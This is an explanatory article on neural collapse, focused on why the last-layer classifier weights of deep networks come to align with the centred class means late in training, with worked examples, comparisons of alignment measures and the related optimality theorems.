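# Why Classifier Weights Align with Class Means at the End of Training

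## What are class means and classifier weights, and what does it mean for them to align?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a set number of classes. Its last step is a linear layer, which holds one weight vector for each class. The network also computes an internal vector for each input, and the average of these vectors over a class is the class mean. If training continues well after the network has labelled every training example correctly, each weight vector tends to end up pointing in the same direction as its class mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this alignment "convergence to self-duality". It was one of four regularities, together named neural collapse, that they found across 21 image classifiers, covering three kinds of network on each of seven datasets.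 The design of a network doesn't require the alignment, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

### The two parts of a classifier

Take a network that has to tell C classes apart. All the layers before the last one act together as a single function, the feature map, which turns an input x into a list of p numbers, h(x). These numbers are the last-layer features. The final linear layer then computes a score for each class c,

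$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the weight vector of class c and $b_c$ is a single number, the bias. The network outputs the class with the highest score. The weight vectors, stacked as rows, make up the matrix W, which has C rows and p columns. There are usually more features than classes. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, give the typical sizes for ResNet, a common image network: 512 features for the 10 classes of the CIFAR10 photographs, and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

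Training adjusts the feature map and W at the same time, in small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are. Most classifiers use cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct class c:

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The squared-error loss is simpler: it sums the squared differences between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. With either loss, practitioners usually add weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. In its simplest form, weight decay is a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, where λ sets the strength. Papyan and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 for most of their networks.

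The training error counts misclassified examples, and the loss can keep falling after that count reaches zero. Suppose there are three classes and the scores for an example of class 1 are (2, 0, 0). The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.24. Doubling the scores to (4, 0, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.04. The loss approaches zero only if the scores grow without limit, so without a penalty it can always fall further. Papyan and colleagues call the period when the error is zero and the loss is still falling the terminal phase of training. In practice, they set its start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because a few images in the datasets are mislabeled.

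### Class means, centring and the simplex frame

Run every training example through the feature map and average the results. The average over all examples is the global mean $\mu_G$, and the average over the examples of class c is the class mean $\mu_c$. The vector that matters for the alignment is the difference between them, the centred class mean

$$m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G.$$

The centred class means are the columns of a p × C matrix M. They add up to zero if every class has the same number of examples.

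There are two reasons to subtract the global mean. First, many networks end the feature map with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All features then have non-negative coordinates, so no two raw class means can be more than 90 degrees apart, however well the network separates the classes. Second, the global mean doesn't help tell classes apart. Adding a fixed vector $a$ to every feature changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c \cdot a$, and the bias $b_c$ can cancel that change, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

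Centred means can spread out further, and the arrangement that matters here is the simplex frame (in full, a simplex equiangular tight frame): C vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(C−1). With three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. In two dimensions the vectors can be

$$m_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad m_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad m_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

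With three classes, the vectors point from the origin to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle between any two vectors shrinks as classes are added, to 96.4 degrees for 10 classes and barely more than 90 for 1,000.

The value −1/(C−1) is the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. If C unit vectors have the same cosine t between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)t. A squared length cannot be negative, so t is at least −1/(C−1), and it equals that only when the vectors sum to zero. A simplex frame therefore puts the classes as far apart as equal angles allow. It needs at least C−1 feature dimensions.

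### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on seven standard datasets and tracked the features and the weights through the terminal phase. They described four tendencies, each of them a limit that the network approaches as training goes on:

1. Variability collapse (NC1). The features of each class shrink onto their class mean, so that the variation within a class goes to zero.
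2. Convergence to a simplex frame (NC2). The centred class means approach equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(C−1).
3. Convergence to self-duality (NC3). The weights and the centred class means become proportional: $W^T/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$. Here $W^T$ is W with rows and columns swapped, and $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
4. Simplification to the nearest class centre (NC4). Given a feature vector, the classifier picks the class whose mean is closest to it in ordinary distance.

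Self-duality is the alignment between classifier weights and class means, and it is separate from whether either set forms a simplex frame. Papyan and colleagues found that the weights, like the means, approach equal lengths and equal angles, but they had to measure the alignment directly because two simplex frames can have any rotation relative to each other. Weights and means could also be proportional without forming simplex frames.

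The pattern does not depend on cross-entropy loss. Han, Papyan and Donoho report that they also found it with squared-error loss, on three networks and five datasets (*Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, AIhub, 2022).

### Why "dual"

A class mean is a point in feature space. A weight vector is a linear function that takes a feature vector and returns a number, the score. The set of all linear functions on feature space is its dual space. Papyan and colleagues describe means and weights as "mathematically quite different objects, living in dual vector spaces". The dot product lets us represent each linear function as a vector in feature space, and "self-dual" means that the weights and means then form the same shape with the same orientation.

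Class means are points and weight vectors represent functions, so a change of units scales them in opposite directions. If one feature is a length in metres and we switch to centimetres, that coordinate of every class mean grows by a factor of 100, and the matching coordinate of every weight vector has to shrink by a factor of 100 to keep the scores the same.

We can do this to the three-class example. Start with the weights equal to the means, so the alignment is perfect. Then double the first coordinate of every feature and halve the first coordinate of every weight vector:

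| Class | Mean = weight, before | Mean, after | Weight, after | Angle between them, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0° |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0.87) | (−0.25, 0.87) | 33° |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−1, −0.87) | (−0.25, −0.87) | 33° |

The scores are still 1 for an example's own class and −0.5 for the other two. The labels are also the same, so the loss is unchanged, whether it is cross-entropy or squared error. Yet two of the three weight vectors are now 33 degrees away from their class means. If the feature map is flexible enough to produce both sets of features, fitting the data does not favor the aligned one. The alignment must come from something else, such as weight decay or the way training moves through the possible solutions.

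Zero training error does not guarantee alignment either. Suppose the features have collapsed onto the original class means, and we turn all three weight vectors clockwise by 40 degrees. An example of class 1 now gets scores of 0.77, 0.17 and −0.94, so its label is still correct, as are those of the other classes by symmetry. Any turn of less than 60 degrees keeps every label correct. The 40-degree turn raises the cross-entropy from 0.37 to 0.55, but doubling the length of the turned weight vectors lowers it to 0.29, below its original value.

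### From alignment to the nearest class mean

Once the weights are proportional to the means and the means have equal lengths, the linear rule and the nearest-mean rule are the same rule. Measure features from the global mean, so that h now stands for the feature vector minus $\mu_G$, and expand the squared distance from h to a centred class mean:

$$\|h - m_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\, m_c \cdot h + \|m_c\|^2.$$

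The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\|m_c\|^2$ if the class means have equal lengths. The mean closest to $h$ is then the one with the largest $m_c \cdot h$. If $w_c = \alpha m_c$ with the same positive $\alpha$ for every class, the class with the largest $m_c \cdot h$ also has the largest score $w_c \cdot h$.

In the three-class example, the point h = (0.2, 0.5) has dot products of 0.20, 0.33 and −0.53 with the three class means, and its squared distances to them are 0.89, 0.62 and 2.36. Class 2 has both the largest dot product and the smallest distance, so both rules choose it. The two rules divide the plane into the same three 120-degree wedges, with one class mean along the middle of each. Papyan and colleagues conclude that no pair of classes is more prone to confusion than any other.

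Both conditions, equal lengths and alignment, are necessary here. The doubled means from the table, (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87), have unequal lengths but still add up to zero. If the weights equal these means, the alignment is perfect. But for the same h the scores are 0.40, 0.23 and −0.63, so the linear rule picks class 1, while the nearest mean is still that of class 2. The rules disagree because the term $\|m_c\|^2$, which is 4 for class 1 and 1.75 for class 2, affects the distance but not the score. The rules can also disagree without alignment, as in the earlier example with equal-length means and weights turned clockwise by 40 degrees. A feature vector of length 1 at an angle of 50 degrees is closest to the mean of class 1, at 0 degrees, but the turned weight vector of class 2, at 80 degrees, gives it the higher score.

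If the features are not centred, the score of class c is $w_c \cdot (h - \mu_G)$ plus a leftover term, $w_c \cdot \mu_G + b_c$, where $b_c$ is the bias. The argument holds only if this term is the same for every class. As one of their measures of neural collapse, Zhu and colleagues track whether it goes to zero during training.

This matters for new inputs, whose features fall between the class means, but it doesn't change the labels of the training examples, whose features are at the means. Papyan and colleagues therefore counted how often the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed on test images, and the count tended toward zero as training went on.

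### Three questions about the alignment

Whether the weights and means of real networks align has to be measured, and the answer can depend on the data, the architecture and the training recipe. To determine mathematically whether the aligned arrangement is best, we first have to define "best", which could mean the lowest loss, the lowest loss plus a penalty, or the widest gap between the right score and the wrong ones. Even if the best solution is unique, training may never reach it, as Zhu and colleagues say about their own proof of optimality. The problem is not convex, so its surface can have more than one valley, and knowing the lowest point does not tell us where a downhill path will stop.

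Kothapalli's (2022) review of the theory, *Neural Collapse*, distinguishes the last two as the "desirability" of the collapsed state and the "dynamics of occurrence". Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from confusing them. Zhu and colleagues found neural collapse with three different training algorithms and attributed it to the geometry of the problem rather than to any algorithm's bias. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that it does not emerge under AdamW, a widely used algorithm. Both could be right if the aligned solution is optimal but AdamW does not reach it.

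"Optimisation dynamics" and "implicit regularisation" are overlapping names for a possible cause of alignment. Optimisation dynamics are the path that training takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines implicit regularisation as a preference among solutions that comes from the algorithm, the starting point, the parameterisation and that path, with no penalty in the objective. According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026), many arrangements drive the cross-entropy toward zero when there is no weight decay, and the training path determines which one results. In that case, the implicit regularisation is an effect of the path.

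## How is the alignment measured, and how close does it get?

Papyan and colleagues define self-duality as a difference between two matrices that goes to zero. The size of that difference is the alignment distance:

$$d = \left\| \frac{W^T}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \right\|_F.$$

Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm removes the overall scale, so d stays the same if every weight grows tenfold. To see what is left, read each matrix as one long vector of pC numbers. Both vectors now have length 1, and the squared length of their difference expands to

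$$d^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2 - 2\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_c w_c \cdot m_c}{\|W\|_F\,\|M\|_F}.$$

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two long vectors, so any value of d converts to an angle:

| Distance d | Squared distance d² | Cosine ρ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 20° |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 29° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 60° |
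| 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 180° |

An untrained network starts very near 1.41 because its random weights are unrelated to its class means. With 512 features and 10 classes, ρ typically differs from zero by about 0.014.

Learning the labels is enough to cause some of the fall in d from 1.41. Suppose the network labels every training example correctly and the classes have equal size. The set of feature vectors that a linear layer assigns to one class is convex, meaning that the average of points in the set is also in it. The network therefore labels each class mean correctly too, so each class mean's score for its own class is higher than the average of its C scores. Summing these inequalities over all classes cancels the biases, and the average scores drop out because the centred class means sum to zero. This leaves $\sum_c w_c \cdot m_c > 0$, so ρ is positive and d is below 1.41.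 The bound is weak, since a d of 1.40 satisfies it. A modest fall in d is therefore not evidence of self-duality, which has to be judged by how close d gets to zero.

### The 2020 measurements

Papyan and colleagues picked their 21 classifiers from 480 trained networks. They trained each of the three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) at 25 learning rates on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, SVHN and STL10, and at 10 learning rates on ImageNet. For each pair of dataset and design, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the selection did not depend on alignment. They trained every network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small batch of examples. They used weight decay and a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next. Training ran for 350 epochs,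 or 300 on ImageNet. They measured the distance on copies of the network saved at certain epochs.

The distance fell during training. The paper shows this as curves, one for each of the 21 pairs, but doesn't give final values in the text. It plots the square of the distance it defines, which makes the remaining gap look smaller. For example, a network whose weights are 20 degrees off has a distance of 0.35, a quarter of the starting value. Its squared distance is 0.12, which is 6% of the squared starting value.

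The curves are good evidence that alignment increases under this recipe across very different datasets. They cannot show what causes the increase, because all 480 networks were trained with momentum and weight decay.

The paper's other plots show the weights and the means each approaching a simplex frame. This plot is needed as well, because the two frames may be rotated relative to each other. For the two triangles in the earlier example, rotated by 40 degrees, ρ is cos 40° = 0.77, so the distance is 0.68.

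### The product measure

Zhu and colleagues measured self-duality differently. They multiplied the two matrices and compared the product with the pattern that a fully collapsed network would produce:

$$\left\| \frac{WM}{\|WM\|_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}J\right) \right\|_F.$$

I is the identity matrix. The entry of WM in row j and column c is $w_j \cdot m_c$, which is the score of class j at the mean of class c, up to a constant that depends only on j. The measure is therefore 0 when every class mean has the same high score for its own class and the same low score for all the others. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 for 200 epochs with the optimisers SGD, Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight) and LBFGS (which also estimates the curvature of the loss). The measure went to zero in all their runs.

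The trouble is that perfectly symmetric scores can go with misaligned weights, and the product measure will not register the misalignment.

Here is a worked example with three classes and two features. Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.63 & -0.82 & -0.82 \\ 0 & 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.41 & 0 \\ -0.20 & 0.71 \\ -0.20 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of M, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, are 2 and 1. W is the pseudo-inverse of M, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has, and its singular values are 1/2 and 1. Multiplying gives

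$$WM = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & 2/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & -1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix} = I - \tfrac13 J,$$

which is exactly the target pattern, so the product measure is 0. For the alignment distance we need three numbers. The sum of the $w_c \cdot m_c$ is the sum of the diagonal of WM, which is 2. The squared norms are $\|M\|_F^2 = 4 + 1 = 5$ and $\|W\|_F^2 = 1/4 + 1 = 1.25$. So

$$\rho = \frac{2}{\sqrt{5 \times 1.25}} = \frac{2}{2.5} = 0.8, \qquad d = \sqrt{2 - 1.6} = 0.63.$$

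These are, up to scale, the matrices from the change of units in the previous section, where two of the three weight vectors ended up 33 degrees from their class means.

The gap between the distance and the product measure can be much wider. If W is the pseudo-inverse of M and r is the ratio of M's two singular values, then the cosine is ρ = 2r/(r² + 1). A ratio of 3 gives a distance of 0.89, and a ratio of 10 gives 1.27, while the product measure stays at 0. The cosine is 1 only if r = 1, which for centred class means is when they form a simplex frame.

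Zhu and colleagues also tested whether $WW^T$ has the simplex pattern, which limits how much this weakens their evidence. If both tests give exactly 0, M must equal a multiple of $W^T$ plus a part at right angles to every weight vector. Only that extra part can then make M and $W^T$ misaligned. It doesn't affect the scores of the training examples, but it raises the alignment distance.

Zhao and colleagues no longer count the product measure as a test of self-duality, and the example supports them. They also remark that the measure must go to zero whenever the weights and the means each approach a simplex frame. This is wrong, because the measure is 0.68 for the two triangles turned by 40 degrees. The measure is still in use. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) defines collapse by class centres proportional to the weight vectors, and then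 tracks it with Zhu and colleagues' metrics.

### Cosines class by class

Other researchers compute the cosine between $w_c$ and $m_c$ for each class separately. Su, Zhang and colleagues define self-duality this way in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), scaling each weight vector and each class mean to length 1 separately. Rupa uses 1 minus the average of these cosines in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026). *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) reports both the cosines and the squared alignment distance.

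Class-by-class cosines are easy to interpret and can show which classes are out of line, but they ignore lengths. If the means form a simplex frame and each weight vector points exactly at its mean, but one weight vector is three times as long as the others, every cosine is 1, yet the alignment distance is 0.51. The classifier then assigns to the class with the long weight vector some points that would otherwise go to its neighbours. In the pseudo-inverse example, the average cosine is 0.89, against 0.80 for the whole matrices, because the weight vectors are shortest where the means are longest.

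Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, also measured how much the cosines vary between classes, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. They call a low value "uniform duality". Variation can be low even when alignment is bad. For example, the 40-degree turn gives every class a cosine of 0.77, with no variation. In their language models, the variation fell clearly as the models got wider, while the average cosine hardly changed.

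Another choice is whether to centre the weights. Adding the same vector a to every weight vector raises each class's score for an input h by the same amount, a·h, so the predictions and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the alignment distance changes. If the weights and means start as the same unit vectors in a simplex frame, and a is a unit vector at right angles to all of them, the distance goes from 0 to 0.77. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) subtracts the average weight vector before it takes the cosines, which would bring them back to 1 in this example. Both conventions are reasonable, but papers that follow different ones can report different alignment for the same network. The choice matters most where the weight vectors have a large sum, as Zhao and colleagues found with AdamW.

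*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) measures alignment by the average squared distance between each feature vector and the weight vector of its class. This distance includes both the scatter of the features around their class mean and the gap between that mean and the weight vector, so it can stay above zero even when the means and weights match perfectly.

### Subspace overlap

The loosest comparison looks only at the spaces that the weights and the features span. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) calls alignment "Level 2" when the two sets of vectors span the same subspace and "Level 3" when the individual directions match as well. It argues that comparing subspaces is the right choice because coordinates inside a network are arbitrary, so a meaningful measure should not change when the coordinates do. The paper proves that a measure unchanged when any invertible matrix acts on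 both subspaces can depend only on the dimension of their intersection.

Subspace overlap therefore doesn't measure how well the weights and class means align within a subspace they share. In the three-class example, the weights and the means span the same plane whatever the angle between them. The overlap is complete even if every weight vector points away from its class mean, which would make the network get every label wrong.

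Xiao and colleagues apply the same matrix to both subspaces, which also differs from how a classifier's weights and features transform. If we multiply every feature by an invertible matrix A, the scores stay the same only if W is multiplied by $A^{-1}$, so the columns of $W^T$ change by the inverse transpose of A. Under this change of coordinates, two subspaces that coincide can stop coinciding, even though the product WM does not change. Training with weight decay also depends on the choice of coordinates, because weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights, which varies with the coordinates. Xiao and colleagues also say that the 2020 paper measured alignment with subspace metrics, but that paper's distance compares the two matrices entry by entry.

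The table puts the measures side by side on the three-class examples:

| Case | Alignment distance | Product measure | Average cosine | Variation of cosines | Same span? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W is the pseudo-inverse of M, singular values 2 and 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.09 | yes |
| Simplex frames, turned by 40° | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0 | yes |
| Simplex frames, one weight vector three times as long | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 | yes |
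| Simplex frames, same vector added to all weights | 0.77 | 0 | 0.71 (1 if centred) | 0 | no |
| Simplex frames, weights reversed | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | yes |

Only the alignment distance is above zero in every row. It is also the one that follows directly from the definition of self-duality, so it is the best default. A single number cannot show whether a mismatch comes from the angles, the lengths or a shared offset, but the other measures can help identify the cause.

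### Why the values stop above zero

Zhao and colleagues report unsquared distances. When they trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD, following the 2020 recipe, the distance ended at 0.35, or 20 degrees. The lowest values in their study, found by searching over learning rates, momentum and weight decay, were around 0.1, or 6 degrees. So real networks can come close to alignment, but an ordinary run may stop well short of it.

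The alignment is incomplete partly because self-duality is a limit and training stops before reaching it. Zhao and colleagues extended some of their SGD runs from 200 epochs to as many as 2,000, and the measures of collapse generally fell further. The learning rate also drops during training, which slows every remaining change. The loss gradient has no component outside the span of the features, so only weight decay can remove the part of W that lies there. Xiao and colleagues prove for fixed features and squared error that this part shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the weight decay. As a rough estimate, with SGD at momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005, 60,000 images in batches of 128, and 200 epochs with two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, almost none of that part survives if the learning rate starts at 0.0679, but about 84% survives if it starts at 0.001.

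The distance also cannot reach zero if the class means form a slightly lopsided frame and the weights compensate to keep the scores symmetric. By the formula above, a 10% difference between the two singular values gives a distance of about 0.10, and a 20% difference gives 0.18.

The class means may also be unable to become perfectly regular. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that a network's deep layers cannot freely rearrange intermediate features that are far from collapsed. The paper therefore studies a model in which the features must stay near a given starting matrix, and the best solution in that model is only close to collapse.

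The loss function affects how close a network gets to alignment in a given time. Rupa trained a fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. It classified all training examples correctly from epoch 10, but the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them never fell below 0.076. In the main experiments, Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, and the ratio dropped below 0.01 by about epoch 310. The alignment measure fell at the same time.

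### No agreed threshold

If the distance never reaches zero, there is no agreed threshold for how small it must be to count as collapse, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They use the value at initialisation as the baseline for no collapse and the smallest value in all their experiments as the reference for collapse. The SGD run that ended at 0.35 had covered about 75% of the way from its starting value to zero.

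A fixed cutoff is hard to apply to every network. Rupa counts a network as collapsed when the ratio of within-class to between-class variation is below 0.01, but relaxes this to 0.05 for shallow networks and for some activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), because those networks don't get any lower. One activation function, SiLU, did not reliably reach even 0.05. These cutoffs are for the features, but a cutoff for alignment would have the same problem, because a cutoff that changes to fit what each network can reach can't be used to compare networks.

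A match between the network's decisions and those of the nearest-mean rule also doesn't show that the weights are aligned. Zhao and colleagues found this match whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other properties of collapse were present.

The scale of the measure also varies. In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues define it with an extra division by the number of classes times the number of features. With 10 classes and 512 features, two unrelated matrices would then score 0.0003. Their tables cannot include this division, because the percentages they give imply a starting value of about 1.41.

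The lack of a threshold has already led to a disagreement. Zhao and colleagues say that *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) concluded from alignment values of around 0.5 that AdamW leads to neural collapse. Those values correspond to an angle of 29 degrees if they are unsquared and 41 degrees if they are squared. Zhao and colleagues reject the conclusion partly because of the size of the values and partly because the weight vectors in a collapsed network must sum to zero, whereas in their own AdamW runs that sum grew during training.

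## If one side is held fixed, does the other line up with it?

Ordinary training changes the classifier weights and the features at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether one follows the other. Freezing one side simplifies the problem. If the features are frozen, only the last layer is trained, and its best form is known. Several groups have instead frozen the last layer of real networks and trained only the features.

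### Fixed features and squared error

Webb and Lowe proved in 1990 which linear classifier has the lowest squared error for a given set of features. The best biases make the average score equal the average target, which has the same effect as subtracting the global mean from the features and 1/C from the targets. What remains is ordinary linear regression. Its solution, as Papyan and colleagues restate it, is

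$$W = \frac1C M^T \Sigma_T^{\dagger}, \qquad b = \frac1C \mathbf{1} - W\mu_G.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance of the features (the average of $(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^T$ over all examples), and † marks the pseudo-inverse. The factor $M^T/C$ comes from the targets, which select only the features of class c for row c. Alone, this factor would point each weight vector exactly at its class mean. The factor $\Sigma_T^{\dagger}$ turns the weights away from directions where the features vary a lot, so whether the weights align depends on the shape of $\Sigma_T$.

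The total covariance is $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$, where $\Sigma_B = MM^T/C$ is the between-class part and $\Sigma_W$, the within-class part, measures the scatter of examples around their class means. Papyan and colleagues add two of the other properties of neural collapse, one at a time.

If the features have collapsed, $\Sigma_W$ is zero and the formula becomes

$$W = \frac1C M^T\left(\frac1C MM^T\right)^{\dagger} = M^T(MM^T)^{\dagger} = M^{\dagger}.$$

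The best weights are the pseudo-inverse of the class means. This is not yet alignment, as the pseudo-inverse example showed.

If the class means also form a simplex frame, the C−1 nonzero singular values of M all equal some number s. The pseudo-inverse replaces each of these with its reciprocal and the transpose keeps them, so $M^{\dagger} = M^T/s^2$, which proves self-duality. In the three-class example, s² is 1.5, so W = (2/3)Mᵀ and every bias is 1/3. An example of class 1 then gets the scores 1, 0 and 0, which are its targets.

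This argument doesn't require full collapse. If the within-class scatter is the same size in every direction, $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity and W is still a multiple of $M^T$. Uneven scatter spoils the alignment. Suppose the three class means stay fixed but the examples spread around them with variance 0.5 along the first axis and none along the second. The formula then gives weights that rely twice as heavily on the second axis as on the first, and the alignment distance is 0.32.

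Once the features have collapsed, the best classifier is not unique. Many classifiers have zero squared error, because we can add to each weight vector anything at right angles to the centred class means and let the biases absorb the change. The pseudo-inverse gives the solution with the smallest weights, so the theorem also requires something that favours small weights, such as weight decay. *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (Han, Papyan and Donoho, 2021) extends the formula to include weight decay. For features with zero global mean, $\Sigma_T$ becomes $\Sigma_T + \lambda I$. The extra term is the same in every direction, so a simplex frame still gives aligned weights, and the part at right angles to the means now has to be zero. If the features have collapsed, a direction with singular value s in M has the value s/(s² + Cλ) in W, instead of 1/s. With 10 classes and λ = 0.0005, this difference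 matters only if s² is not much larger than 0.005.

### Fixed features and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has no best classifier on features that a linear layer can separate, since larger weights always lower the loss. The weights can still settle on a direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent without any penalty converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier. For several classes, that is the solution of

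$$\min_W \sum_c \|w_c\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_c - w_{c'})\cdot h \ge 1$$

for every example h of class c and every other class c′. In words, it is the smallest set of weights that keeps the correct score at least 1 ahead of each wrong score.

Papyan and colleagues substitute collapsed features into this problem. Every feature vector h of class c becomes the class mean $m_c$, measured from the global mean, which leaves C(C−1) constraints. The proof then has four steps.

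1. Any part of W at right angles to all the class means adds to the norm and does nothing for the constraints, so the solution has no such part.
2. Add up all the constraints. The class means sum to zero, so the terms with mismatched classes cancel and the total on the left is $C\sum_c w_c\cdot m_c$. The total on the right is C(C−1). Hence $\sum_c w_c\cdot m_c \ge C-1$.
3. Minimise ½‖W‖² under this single constraint. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint. The first gradient is W and the second is $M^T$, so $W = \kappa M^T$ with $\kappa = (C-1)/\|M\|_F^2$.
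4. Check the original constraints. For a simplex frame, every gap $(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot m_c$ comes out as exactly 1, so all of them hold. Since step 3 solved an easier problem, a solution that also satisfies the harder one must be optimal for it.

For the three-class example κ is 2/3, so cross-entropy and squared error lead to the same matrix.

Only step 4 uses the simplex frame. Steps 1 to 3 work for any centred class means, but without the simplex frame the argument can fail at step 4. For example, take the stretched means (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87). Step 3 gives κ = 0.27, which puts class 1 ahead of the others by 1.6 but class 2 ahead of class 3 by only 0.4. The constraints hold on average but fail for that pair. The true max-margin weights for these means are again the pseudo-inverse, at an alignment distance of 0.63.

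The Soudry theorem covers almost every separable dataset, meaning all but a set of measure zero, and datasets in which all examples of a class coincide belong to that set. For a simplex frame, we can show the alignment directly. If W is a multiple of $M^T$, the classifier assigns the same probability q to every wrong class on each example, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to W is $-qM^T$. Gradient descent starting from W = 0 therefore keeps W a multiple of $M^T$.

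The other condition is time, because alignment by this route can stay incomplete for a very long time. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction of the weights converges only logarithmically in the loss. Without weight decay, the part of the initial weights that lies outside the span of the features stays, and training only makes the rest larger. Halving the initial part's share requires doubling the learned part, which in the three-class example roughly squares the loss, say from 0.01 to 0.0001.

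### What the theorems leave open

Papyan and colleagues conclude that evidence for the first two properties, collapsed features and a simplex frame, should always come with evidence for the other two. This holds if the classifier is optimal for its features. The theorems don't explain why the features collapse or why their means spread into a simplex frame, so they reduce the question about alignment to a question about the features.

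The same paper offers a separate argument for the frame. Suppose each feature vector is its class mean plus a little random noise, equal in all directions, and no class mean is longer than 1. As the noise shrinks, the error rate of a linear classifier falls roughly like exp(−β/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The largest possible β is C/(4(C−1)). Only a simplex frame reaches it, and the class means themselves are then optimal weights. But training does not optimise β, and Papyan and colleagues leave it to future research to explain how training finds the same solution.

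### How close trained classifiers stay to the best one

The theorems also assume that the network's classifier is optimal for its features. Whether this is true of real networks is an empirical matter, and Han and colleagues tested it for squared error. They split the loss exactly into two parts. The first is the loss that the network would have if its last layer were replaced by the least-squares classifier $W_{LS}$ for the current features. The second is the extra loss that comes from the difference between the real W and $W_{LS}$:

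$$\frac12 \,\mathrm{tr}\left\{(W - W_{LS})\,(\Sigma_T + \mu_G\mu_G^T + \lambda I)\,(W - W_{LS})^T\right\}.$$

In this formula, W includes the biases as an extra column, and each feature vector has an extra 1 at the end. The first part splits further into a term for the scatter within classes and a term for the prediction error at the class means.

Han and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and STL10, using the 2020 paper's training recipe but with squared error. From an early epoch through the terminal phase, the extra loss was negligible next to the term for within-class scatter. The error at the class means shrank fastest. ResNet and DenseNet on STL10 converged more slowly or showed trends that didn't match the rest. They suspect that STL10's larger images are the cause. They used only datasets with ten classes because squared error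 needs an extra rescaling to work well with more.

Han and colleagues call the set of all states with $W = W_{LS}$ the central path, and their networks stay near it. This is the best direct evidence that the weights track the features during ordinary training, at least under squared error, but it is limited because a small extra loss does not always mean a small difference in weights. The formula weights the difference by the variance of the features, and in directions where the features don't vary, only λ is left. In the three-class example with collapsed features and λ = 0.0005, adding a component of equal size to the best weights, at right angles to the means, raises the loss by only 0.0003 but increases the alignment distance from 0 to 0.77. That rise in loss would be hard to notice next to a within-class term of 0.01. The test is stricter late in training, because once the features have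 collapsed, the whole remaining loss is about as small as that rise.

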